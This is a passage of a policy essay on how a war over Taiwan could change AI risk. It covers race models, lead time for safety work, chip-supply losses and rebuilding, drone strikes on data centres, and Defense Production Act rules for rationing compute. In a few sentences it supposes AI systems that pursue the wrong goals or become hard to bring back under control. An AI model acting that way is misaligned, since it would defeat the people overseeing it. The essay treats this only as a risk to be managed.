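*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, so the harm cancels out when each one decides whether to wait or deploy, and no disaster is large enough to deter anyone. But the risk cancels out only if it is the same whether a state waits or deploys. In the paper's worked example it isn't, because haste raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 31 percent. The risk would be nearly the same either way if leaders were sure that the enemy was about to deploy something just as dangerous, and wartime leaders could easily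 convince themselves of that, whether or not it was true.

### Whether a war would leave enough for a race

A war might also use up the money and attention that an AI race needs. Governments would be replacing ships and missiles, securing fuel, and dealing with a recession, and however much they spent, they could not buy chips that Taiwan was unable to deliver. Many leaders might ignore superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Such leaders would fund AI that could find targets or guide drones this year before funding a more general system that might be ready in three years.

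*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon, but agree that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. A war over Taiwan could start that narrower race without starting a race to superintelligence. In that case, the war would raise the risk of misuse and accidents with existing models more than the risk of losing control of much stronger ones.

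The objection is most convincing for a short war. In a long one, governments would have time to organise large projects, and labs would still have the chips they owned when the fighting began. Heavy losses could also make leaders more interested in a technology that seemed able to end the war on their terms.

### What talks and verification could change

In their 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that teams choose their precautions once, without negotiating or inspecting each other's work. They suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging projects, and could agree to take more precautions than they would if they only competed. A RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, to its model could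 create conditions for cooperation.

Restraint may even be possible without a formal agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The leading firm can race to a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pause until the research or its rival catches up. Under some conditions this is an equilibrium, so neither firm gains by abandoning it. But racing can also be an equilibrium, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Restraint becomes more likely when the firms care more about the distant future, but a government that fears losing a war this year has little reason to care about it.

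Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept monitoring of a limit on superintelligence, even if it were technically possible. War would make inspections far harder to arrange, and even informal restraint requires the leading country to know roughly how close its rival is. Without inspectors, each government would rely on its intelligence agencies to estimate this, and a government that overestimated the enemy's progress could abandon a pause it would otherwise have kept.

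## The case that the outcome depends on timing, on who is ahead and on the peace

Some people accept both arguments and conclude that a war could give researchers years they would not otherwise have, or could start a reckless race. Which effect mattered more would depend on how advanced AI was when the fighting began, how the war ended, and who was ahead afterwards.

The conditions matter because even careful estimates tend to count only the effects that raise risk or only those that lower it. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger forecast that an invasion would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. They attribute 0.9 points to nuclear war and 0.6 to AI and biological risks together. In *An invasion of Taiwan is uncomfortably likely*, the forum discussion of the forecast, McGuire assumes that lost cooperation with China accounts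 for 40 percent of the added risk. AI and biological risks make up the same share of the forecast, so the AI figure seems to rest on lost cooperation alone. Including the delay to AI development from missing chips could lower that figure, perhaps below zero.

### Who is ahead afterwards

A lab with a long lead can stop to test or repair a model and still be first. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that strong international cooperation would leave about ten years for safety work, a lead secured by the US government one to three years, and a leading company's own lead two to nine months.

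A war could delay dangerous AI by years and still leave researchers less time to study the first dangerous models. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it delays every lab by three years but cuts the leader's margin from twelve months to two. Researchers would gain three years with today's kind of model but lose ten months with the first dangerous ones, because the leader could spend only two months testing those before it lost its lead.

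Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they can learn a great deal. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on labs to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that an extra year or two, if labs spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. But he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down.

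Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that when rivals are nearly level, labs feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper claims that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. The argument about close rivals is less tied to Anthropic's interests, since it matches the race model, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when it knows a rival is near.

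It is unclear how a war would change the United States' lead over China in AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its advantage in compute, because China also relies on Taiwanese chips and Washington would stop chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. The balance of compute would then depend on how quickly each country expanded its own chip production. A commenter under *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* fears that losing Taiwan would instead leave the two countries with about the same compute. Neither would then have "a lead to burn" by slowing down if its AI turned out to be pursuing the wrong goals.

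Near-equality might also make a deal easier, because a trailing country has little reason to sign a limit that fixes its rival's advantage, and the leader has little reason to give that advantage up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed slowing down while keeping America ahead, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China could react violently if its leaders agree with David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who is quoted in Lawfare as saying that neither country can risk the other gaining a decisive advantage. The Cold War offers a precedent for a deal between near-equals, since the first limits on Soviet and American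 long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. Anthropic, however, expects talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

A lead helps even without trust, but only if the leader uses it to proceed more cautiously. According to Kumari, Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government with that attitude might not use its lead for caution at all. If the two sides are level, that helps only if they can bargain and check on each other, which they could hardly do just after a war. A shrinking lead would therefore probably do the most harm in the first years of peace, and might help later if contact resumed.

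### How far AI has got when the war begins

If a war came before AI could do much of its own research, labs would still depend on chips that had not yet been made. A commenter under *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers an invasion in January 2027. If prewar trends put AI that could automate programming after January 2029, the leading lab could no longer reach it by increasing its compute tenfold. The delay could be long, and it would give researchers more time before the most dangerous systems existed.

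Once AI systems can replace human researchers, a lab can run many copies of them on the chips it already has, so losing the supply of new chips would no longer prevent rapid progress. A small lead would also matter more. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, AI makes research 150 times faster by the decisive stage. At that rate, a three-month lead equals about 37 years of research at the old pace.

In a late war, models would also be more useful as weapons. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them without human help. It also says that the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a state could field a new military capability within weeks. Governments might therefore get dangerous models immediately, while the chip shortage would take months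 or years to slow the development of better ones.

The date of the war could also affect what the two sides attack. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, China's own chip factories would have a good chance of surviving a war that was not mainly about AI. In a later war, leaders who believed that AI would decide the balance of power would have more reason to destroy factories and data centres. Such attacks could delay AI progress even after AI had begun to do its own research, but only if they destroyed most of the chips already in use.

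A war in the near future could come before or after this point. According to The Indian Express, Amodei believes that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their own successors. That falls short of replacing the researchers, and nobody knows how many more chips labs would need for AI to do that.

### A simulation with two invasion dates

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, the amateur simulation based on AI 2027, estimates the effect of timing by comparing the loss of Taiwan in March 2026 with its loss in November 2026. It adds up a lab's progress month by month, based on the lab's compute. In the first version, monthly progress is proportional to the square root of compute, so a lab with four times the chips works twice as fast. In the second version, which is meant for a world in which AI systems do the research, monthly progress is proportional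 to compute.

In the simulation, the leading American lab's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year before the invasion, and its Chinese rival's grows fivefold. Chinese labs merge in May 2026, which multiplies the rival's compute by 2.5. American labs merge as soon as the invasion happens, which multiplies the leading American lab's compute by the same factor. In the first version, the Chinese lab also steals an American model in January 2027.

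In the second version, the Chinese lab catches up 37 months after May 2025 if the invasion comes in March 2026, and after 41 months if it comes in November. Delaying the war by eight months therefore delays the result by only four. Other assumptions matter more. If the American labs don't merge, the Chinese lab catches up after 33 months instead of 41. If the cut in chip supplies applied to both labs instead of only one, the simulation's formulas imply that the Chinese lab would catch up more than three years later.

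The simulation's assumption that China's compute supply stays uncut is hard to defend. In the simulation, the Chinese lab adds compute after a November 2026 invasion at more than a quarter of the merged American labs' prewar rate. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The gap between these figures is very large, although the two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing and Huawei is not China's only supplier.

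In the first version, the merger initially more than makes up for the lost chips. With a November 2026 invasion, the leading American lab reaches the simulation's target about two months sooner than it would with neither an invasion nor a merger. The theft endangers its lead because it gives the Chinese lab everything the American one has learned and roughly doubles the Chinese lab's total progress. According to the post, the United States would keep its lead without the theft, which could also happen in peacetime.

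The simulation is therefore weak evidence that a few months' difference in timing would decide the outcome. Its two dates are also too close together to compare a war before AI takes over research with a war afterwards. Its results depend mostly on whose chip supply a war would cut, whether governments would merge their labs, and whether the labs could protect their models from theft.

### How the war ends

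A deal to end the conflict could include lifting American export controls on chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that this might happen before a full-scale war, after China had blockaded Taiwan or taken some outlying islands. An American government that did not expect very powerful AI soon might place little value on the controls, and might even see lifting them as a way to open a market for American companies. China's labs could then catch up quickly, and the delay would already be over. The deal would also leave both countries relying on the same factories, so each might have something to lose by breaking later agreements.

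Capturing Taiwan's factories would not guarantee China their output. *Open questions on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* asks whether Beijing would find them too expensive to keep running after a war. The factories would also need foreign machines, spare parts and engineers, which the supplying countries would probably refuse to provide. A Chinese victory could therefore reduce the American lead much less than one might expect.

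If the fighting stopped without a settlement, the world might divide into two closed blocs, each with its own chips and models. The American bloc would probably pull ahead, because China still lacks extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale, according to Anthropic. But with almost no trade, travel or shared research, neither side would know how large the lead was, so leaders in Washington might act as if they were two months ahead when they were two years ahead.

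A crisis could also frighten both governments into an agreement, as some past crises have done, but what it covered would depend on what frightened them. After a near-collision between warships, they might agree on rules for ships and leave AI alone. They would have more reason to limit AI if a model had misbehaved in a way that threatened both of them. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* lists a mutual slowdown among the few ways humanity survives its scenario, and suggests that AI systems that were hard to bring back under control might prompt one. A chip shortage could make an agreement to limit AI easier to check, because inspectors would have fewer working factories to watch.

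### Five scenarios compared

The scenarios below are illustrations, and the predictions are inferences from each view's reasoning. The views differ most clearly over a limited war, because losing the factories would hold AI back for years, but governments would still have the money, organisation and existing chips to race.

| Scenario | A war lowers the risk by slowing AI | A war raises the risk through hostility | The effect depends on conditions |
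|---|---|---|---|
| **Short quarantine:** weeks of ship inspections, chips still leave by air | Almost no change | Slightly more risk, as both governments treat AI more as a security matter | Slightly more risk, unless the scare leads to talks |
| **Long blockade:** months without chip exports, factories intact | Less risk while it lasts, with some catching up afterwards | More risk, as governments push labs to do more with the chips they have | Less risk if it comes early and the leader keeps its margin; more if a settlement gives China the chips |
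| **Limited war:** factories destroyed, fighting stays around Taiwan | Much less risk for several years | Much more risk, with secret state projects and little contact | Depends on who rebuilds first and whether AI can already do its own research |
| **Great-power war:** attacks on each other's power grids and data centres | The longest delay, at a terrible human cost | The strongest pressure to use unreliable AI, unless the destruction leaves too little to build it with | Less AI risk if it comes early; more if enough data centres survive a late war |
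| **Seizure without a fight:** Taiwan gives in, factories keep working | Little benefit, since chip production continues | Less risk than in a war, but more than before if Washington starts racing harder | More risk if China gains the output and the American lead disappears; less if near-equality leads to a deal |

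## How much computing power would be lost, and for how long

If a war cut off Taiwan's chip supply, new AI chips would stop arriving, but those already in data centres would keep working. A year without deliveries would still matter a lot, because AI companies have been buying chips so fast that most of their stock is new. At recent growth rates, a year's deliveries add more AI computing power than the whole world had at the start of the year.

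### How much is installed and how fast it grows

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. Its *AI chip sales* defines these as the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second, on paper, divided by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The stock had tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old.

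Growth has been a little slower since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If companies added 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock would be about 40 million at the end of 2026, or 2.7 times what it was a year earlier. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but it is close to the 2.6-fold annual growth given in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

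Measuring only raw calculation speed understates what a cut-off would take away. Newer chips also have faster memory and faster links to one another, which matter a great deal when a model works through a long task. By a measure that includes these, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year. That improvement comes with new chips, so it would stop if no new chips arrived.

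Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and the frontier labs used only a minority of the total. A lab could therefore keep adding computing power for a time during a cut-off by taking over chips that other customers use now, if owners or governments gave it priority.

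### What factories outside Taiwan could supply

At first, suppliers outside Taiwan could provide very little finished hardware. Chmura, an American consultancy, calculates that 94 percent of US imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, came from Taiwan as of January 2026. Some of the rest probably also contained Taiwanese silicon.

*TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) describes TSMC's plan for ten factories and two advanced packaging plants in Arizona. But until packaging starts there in 2028 or 2029, wafers made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan to be packaged into AI chips. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition with China reaches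 a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

Samsung and Intel are the most likely substitutes for TSMC. Jacobs reports that Samsung is investing about $45 billion in two factories in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla is the first major customer. Intel is expanding in Arizona and may build a $100 billion campus in Ohio. The US government took a 10 percent stake in Intel, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company and work with it on AI chips, partly to give the United States a domestic alternative. Neither Samsung nor Intel could take over Nvidia's orders right away, because engineers lay out a chip for one foundry's process, and adapting a complex design to another would probably take a year or more.

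China's chip factories would keep running, but their output is small and would go to Chinese users. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits, so its best process fits about half as many transistors per unit of area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

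Memory limits Huawei's output even more. Roughly 430,000 of its 2026 chips rely on South Korean memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out during the year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing a generation of this memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

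If a cut-off began in 2027, American labs might receive well under 10 percent of their usual deliveries in the first year. In 2030 they could receive much more. These are inferences from construction schedules, which an emergency programme might speed up and a shortage of Taiwanese engineers and parts might delay.

### How long rebuilding would take

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two recovery estimates, 20 months and about 15 years, which measure different things. The 20-month estimate is how long rivals would need to match TSMC's technology. Samsung and Intel already have advanced factories and trained staff, so they would be improving existing processes. But a company can match TSMC's best chips and still make far fewer of them. The 15-year estimate is how long the whole industry's output, from car parts to phones, might stay at the level of the early 2000s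 after the loss of Taiwan's factories, its specialised suppliers and much of its engineers' know-how. That estimate was made before production began in Arizona.

The supply of AI chips would probably take less than 15 years to recover, because they need relatively few wafers. Nvidia's current chips each contain two large pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres. About 60 of these pieces fit on a wafer, so the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 need roughly 200,000 wafers, plus extra to make up for faulty pieces. Chipmakers worldwide process many millions of wafers a year. A government that put AI ahead of phones and cars could restore the supply of AI chips long before the rest of the industry recovered, if it also had the packaging and memory.

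Twenty months looks like too short an estimate if Taiwan's plants are destroyed. TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than four years, even in peacetime. Governments in a hurry could speed up permitting and pay for round-the-clock construction, but everyone would be ordering the same machines from the same few toolmakers. An AI chip shortage lasting several years seems more likely than either published figure. If a blockade left the factories undamaged, they might need only months to restart.

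### A worked example

Suppose the world's stock of compute is growing steadily, tripling every year, when a war cuts the supply of new chips to 10 percent of its prewar rate for two years. Just before the war, new chips are adding about 1.1 times the existing stock per year (the natural logarithm of 3). Ten percent of that is 0.11 per year, so after two years the stock would be 1.22 times its prewar size, compared with 9 times without the war.

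The old trend would have reached 1.22 after about two months, so the cut-off sets compute back by about 1.8 years. If deliveries then resume at their old rate of growth, compute stays that far behind. The assumed growth rate makes almost no difference to the delay, which would still be about 1.8 years if the stock had been growing 2.5-fold or even 1.5-fold a year, although the world would have lost less computing power.

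AI also improves because researchers find better methods. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. If methods also triple in efficiency every year, effective compute would grow 81-fold in two years of peace, or four triplings. In the cut-off it would grow only 11-fold (1.22 × 9), or about 2.2 triplings, so progress would continue at about 55 percent of its former pace.

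This is too optimistic, because experiments on new methods also need chips. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation. Setting both of its exponents to 1 is a simple choice that fits methods and compute tripling together before the war. If labs keep spending the same share of their compute on experiments, the equation then implies that methods improve 3.4-fold in two years instead of ninefold. Effective compute grows 4.2-fold over the same period, and progress falls to about a third of its former pace.

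The table varies the assumptions for the same two years. All its figures are illustrations.

| New chips during the cut-off | Stock after two years (9 in peacetime) | Delay in compute | Pace of progress if methods still triple every year | Pace of progress if methods slow down too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.0 years | 50% | 26% |
| 10% of the prewar flow | 1.22 | 1.8 years | 55% | 33% |
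| 10%, and a tenth of installed chips fail each year | 1.02 | 2.0 years | 50% | 27% |
| 10%, plus three months' deliveries already in warehouses | 1.49 | 1.6 years | 59% | 41% |
| 30% | 1.66 | 1.5 years | 62% | 43% |
| 50% | 2.10 | 1.3 years | 67% | 51% |

The row with warehouses is included because stored chips might delay the effect of a cut-off. According to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association found that many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. That finding covers all kinds of chips. AI chips are scarcer, and companies tend to install them as soon as they can, so the three months' worth assumed in that row may be too high.

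A longer cut-off would both extend the delay and slow progress further. After five years at 10 percent of the prewar flow of chips, the stock of computing power would be 1.55 times its prewar level, instead of 243 times. If progress in methods also slowed, because each new method would be harder to find and labs would have few additional chips for the search, overall progress would average 23 percent of its prewar pace over the five years.

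An individual lab could do better than the world as a whole by increasing its share of the world's compute. If that share doubled, the lab would regain about seven and a half months of prewar growth. But this would leave less compute for other users, and the lab could only keep doing it until it had most of the chips.

### Wear, spare parts, memory and power

In peacetime, worn-out chips scarcely affect the total because new chips far outnumber them, so Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its count of chip sales. It says AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figures are disputed. Once deliveries nearly stopped, failures would matter much more. In the example, if we assume that a tenth of installed chips failed each year, the few new chips would do little more than replace them. Most chips would be no more than two years old when the war began, which would help limit failures.

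A chip also needs a working server. Power supplies, circuit boards, cooling parts and network equipment all fail, and Taiwanese companies make many of them. Owners could strip broken servers for parts or run chips more gently to make them last. They would probably also keep old chips that they would otherwise have replaced with more energy-efficient ones.

Most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, so if the war stayed around Taiwan, there would for a while be more memory than processors to use it. If South Korea were attacked or its sea routes closed, the new American packaging plants would have processors but no memory. South Korea and Japan also import most of their fuel by sea, so a wider war could stop their chip factories even if the factories weren't attacked.

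American data centres depend much less on that shipping. In peacetime, companies struggle to find enough electricity for new sites, but data centres already in operation have their supply. With few new chips, many of the planned power stations would have nothing to run. Energy would limit the making of chips more than their use. The Iran war of 2026 was a mild example. Chmura warned of shortages in Taiwan of energy and helium, both of which chip factories need. According to an April 2026 assessment in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the growth of compute, though it could slow the construction of data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

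### Attacks on data centres

A war could also destroy some of the stock. On 1 March 2026, a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The drone strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates cloud region. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's facilities.

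Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain caused outages that affected banking and payments, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Amazon described structural damage and loss of power, and expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). The attacks disrupted ordinary cloud services, and no count of AI chips lost has been published. But they show that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets, and that cheap drones can shut them down.

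The main American sites would be much harder for China to reach than the Emirates were for Iran. Since 2022, 72 percent of new AI compute has gone to the United States, mostly far from any Chinese launcher. A missile strike on the American mainland would risk nuclear war, so sabotage and cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply are more plausible in a limited conflict. The targets are few, however. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

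Destroyed chips would also take longer to replace during a cut-off. In the worked example, if an attack destroyed a fifth of the stock, replacing those chips would take about two months of deliveries in peacetime, but nearly two years at 10 percent of the prewar flow. The longer delay gives each side more reason to attack the other's data centres and to defend its own.

### The shock to investment

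The 2022 industry report that Mickle describes estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce US economic output by 11 percent, about twice the fall in the 2008 recession. According to The Straits Times, any serious disruption would be expected to halt the American AI investment boom and shake stock markets, which depend heavily on a few technology companies.

AI companies have become more exposed to such a shock. Investment in data centres, their hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of US output in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter of 2026 the five largest cloud companies would spend more on capital investment than their businesses generated in cash. They would then need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

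During a complete cut-off, a financial crash would at first add little to the loss of compute, because even companies with money would have no new chips to buy. A lab that could no longer pay its bills might close, but someone else could use the chips it had rented. Later, the crash would hold back the construction of new factories, because chipmakers build them when customers commit to buying the output, and customers short of money would commit to less. Governments could pay for the factories instead, as the US government has partly done with Intel, but they would also have a war to fund.

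A quarantine of Taiwan could reduce computing power more by cutting investment than by stopping shipments. Chips could still leave by air, but frightened investors might stop funding the companies that buy them. Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution told Fox News (*Hormuz chaos sparks warning*, 2026) that Americans with retirement savings "would feel it right away" if China moved to choke off Taiwan. If chip purchases fell by half for a year and nothing else went wrong, computing power would end the year about seven months behind its previous trend.

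### What happens to the American lead in compute

Estimates of the starting ratio of American to Chinese AI compute differ by roughly a factor of two. Epoch AI calculates that about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16 to 1. The two estimates may count chips differently, for example by location or by owner. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

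A war would probably widen the gap at first. Chinese companies also train models on chips they rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that these rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. In a war, the United States and its partners could cut off access to the rented chips within days, and most smuggling would stop because there would be few new chips to smuggle. New American controls in late 2026 already threaten some of this supply, so part of the loss may happen even without a war. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, which would offset some of the loss.

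After that, the gap would tend to narrow. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* describes two separate production systems for American and Chinese AI chips, and a cut-off would hit the American one much harder.

Assumed numbers can illustrate how quickly the gap would close. Suppose the United States starts with 29 million H100-equivalents and China with 4 million, which are their shares of a world stock of 40 million. The United States receives no new chips, while China adds 1 million in the first year and doubles its output every year after that. The ratio falls from about 7 to 1 to about 4 to 1 after two years, and China overtakes during the fifth year. If China starts with only 1.8 million, as a ratio of 16 to 1 would imply, it still overtakes in the fifth year, because wartime production accounts for nearly all its chips by then.

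Both assumptions favour China. Huawei nearly doubled its output in 2026, but it relied partly on foreign memory that is running out. A war would also end China's purchases of foreign chipmaking tools and make spare parts for its existing ones hard to get. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* discusses a projection that stopping tool exports now could leave China making about a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. That projection is for peacetime, when American companies can still use Taiwan, but losing access to tools would affect Chinese factories similarly in a war. The United States would be very unlikely to go five years without new chips, given the plants already under construction in Arizona and Texas.

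A cut-off of a year or two would almost certainly leave the United States with several times China's compute. Beyond about five years, the balance would depend on which country builds chip factories faster, and on whether either bombs or sabotages the other's. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might try to disable American chip plants, for instance by cyberattack, and that the United States would probably retaliate in kind. If both succeeded, hardly anyone would be making advanced chips, and the larger American stock of chips would matter more.

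The wider economic damage would probably be greater for China than for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption of chip supplies as America's, and the 2022 industry report predicted that output would fall by 16 percent in China and 11 percent in the United States. These figures cover the whole economy, so they are a poor guide to the supply of AI chips, but the damage would affect how much each government could afford to spend on new factories.

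China's best models are only about six months behind America's, according to 80,000 Hours, even though China has less computing power. China has stayed this close partly by using American chips and learning from American models, and a war would make both harder. China could therefore gain on the United States in compute and still fall further behind in model quality, at least for the first year or two.

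## Who would get the remaining chips

If a war stopped Taiwan's exports, the armed forces, intelligence agencies, hospitals, banks and labs would together want more computing power than America's existing chips could supply. The government could let buyers bid for the available computing power, or allocate it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law.

### What the Act allows

The Defense Production Act's strongest powers are in Title I, which covers priorities and allocations. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two of them. The first lets the government require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. Agencies use it regularly, including for software and IT services. The second is much broader. It lets the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and "allocate materials, services,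 and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. Rationing chips would require this second power.

The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, energy production, and the protection and repair of critical infrastructure, as well as military programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A hospital network or a bank's payment system could therefore qualify.

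The president can control how a material reaches the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting that market. AI chips would probably pass both tests within weeks of a blockade. Under the federal regulation (eCFR), the commerce secretary must send the finding to the president for approval through the president's national security and homeland security advisers.

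### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department runs the system for prioritising defence orders under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System*. A rated order is a purchase that carries a priority rating, DO or DX, and a code for the programme it supports, such as A7 for defence electronics. It must also have a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count), an authorised signature and a statement that it is for national defence. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before unrated orders. The department can override all of these priorities with a direct instruction.

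The company cannot charge more than it charges comparable customers, and it must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain. It can't use earlier promises to ordinary customers as a reason to refuse. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. Companies had 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) amended the rules.

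Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chip company can deliver 100,000 chips in a quarter. It has accepted DX orders for 20,000, DO orders for 50,000 and ordinary orders for 900,000. The cloud companies and labs that placed the ordinary orders would share the remaining 30,000. If agencies had placed DO orders for 150,000, only the first 80,000 accepted would arrive on time. A later DO order would have to wait, even if it was more urgent, unless the Commerce Department stepped in.

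A company may refuse a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment, if the order is for something it doesn't supply, or if the order is for something it makes or buys only for its own use and hasn't sold for two years. These grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the government can withdraw them. If it did, a company that wanted to refuse would have to argue that the Act itself did not permit the order.

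### New chips, rented chips and a lab's own cluster

The government could most easily claim priority for new chips. Because Nvidia sells chips, it would have to accept a rated order for them and put the buyer ahead of Microsoft or OpenAI. TSMC's Arizona factory and American server assemblers would have to give the order priority too. But the US can't legally compel factories in Taiwan or South Korea to do the same, and priority would help little if no chips arrived. Until advanced packaging starts in Arizona, the government would be competing mainly for chips already in warehouses and data centres.

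The rules cover services as well as goods, so the government could also claim computing power in a commercial cloud. The Pentagon could order the use of 50,000 chips for three months, and a cloud company would have few grounds to refuse. It is less clear whether the company would have to remove a customer who was already using the chips, because the rules are written around production and delivery dates, which suit a factory better than a five-year lease on a running cluster. A customer who was removed would probably have trouble suing, because the rules protect companies that break other contracts to comply. A cloud company might also resist an order by arguing that part of what it sells is a communications service, because the rules exclude some of those from the Commerce Department's powers.

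A lab's own cluster has the most protection. If the lab has used it only for its own work for two years, it can refuse a rated order for computing time, at least until the Commerce Department directs otherwise. If it has rented some out, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it rented. A lab that had rented out 20,000 of its 200,000 chips would have to give up about 20,000. Labs that rent from a cloud company don't have this protection, because the government would send the order to the cloud company. Either way, the government could place a rated order for the lab's finished models, since the lab already sells access to them.

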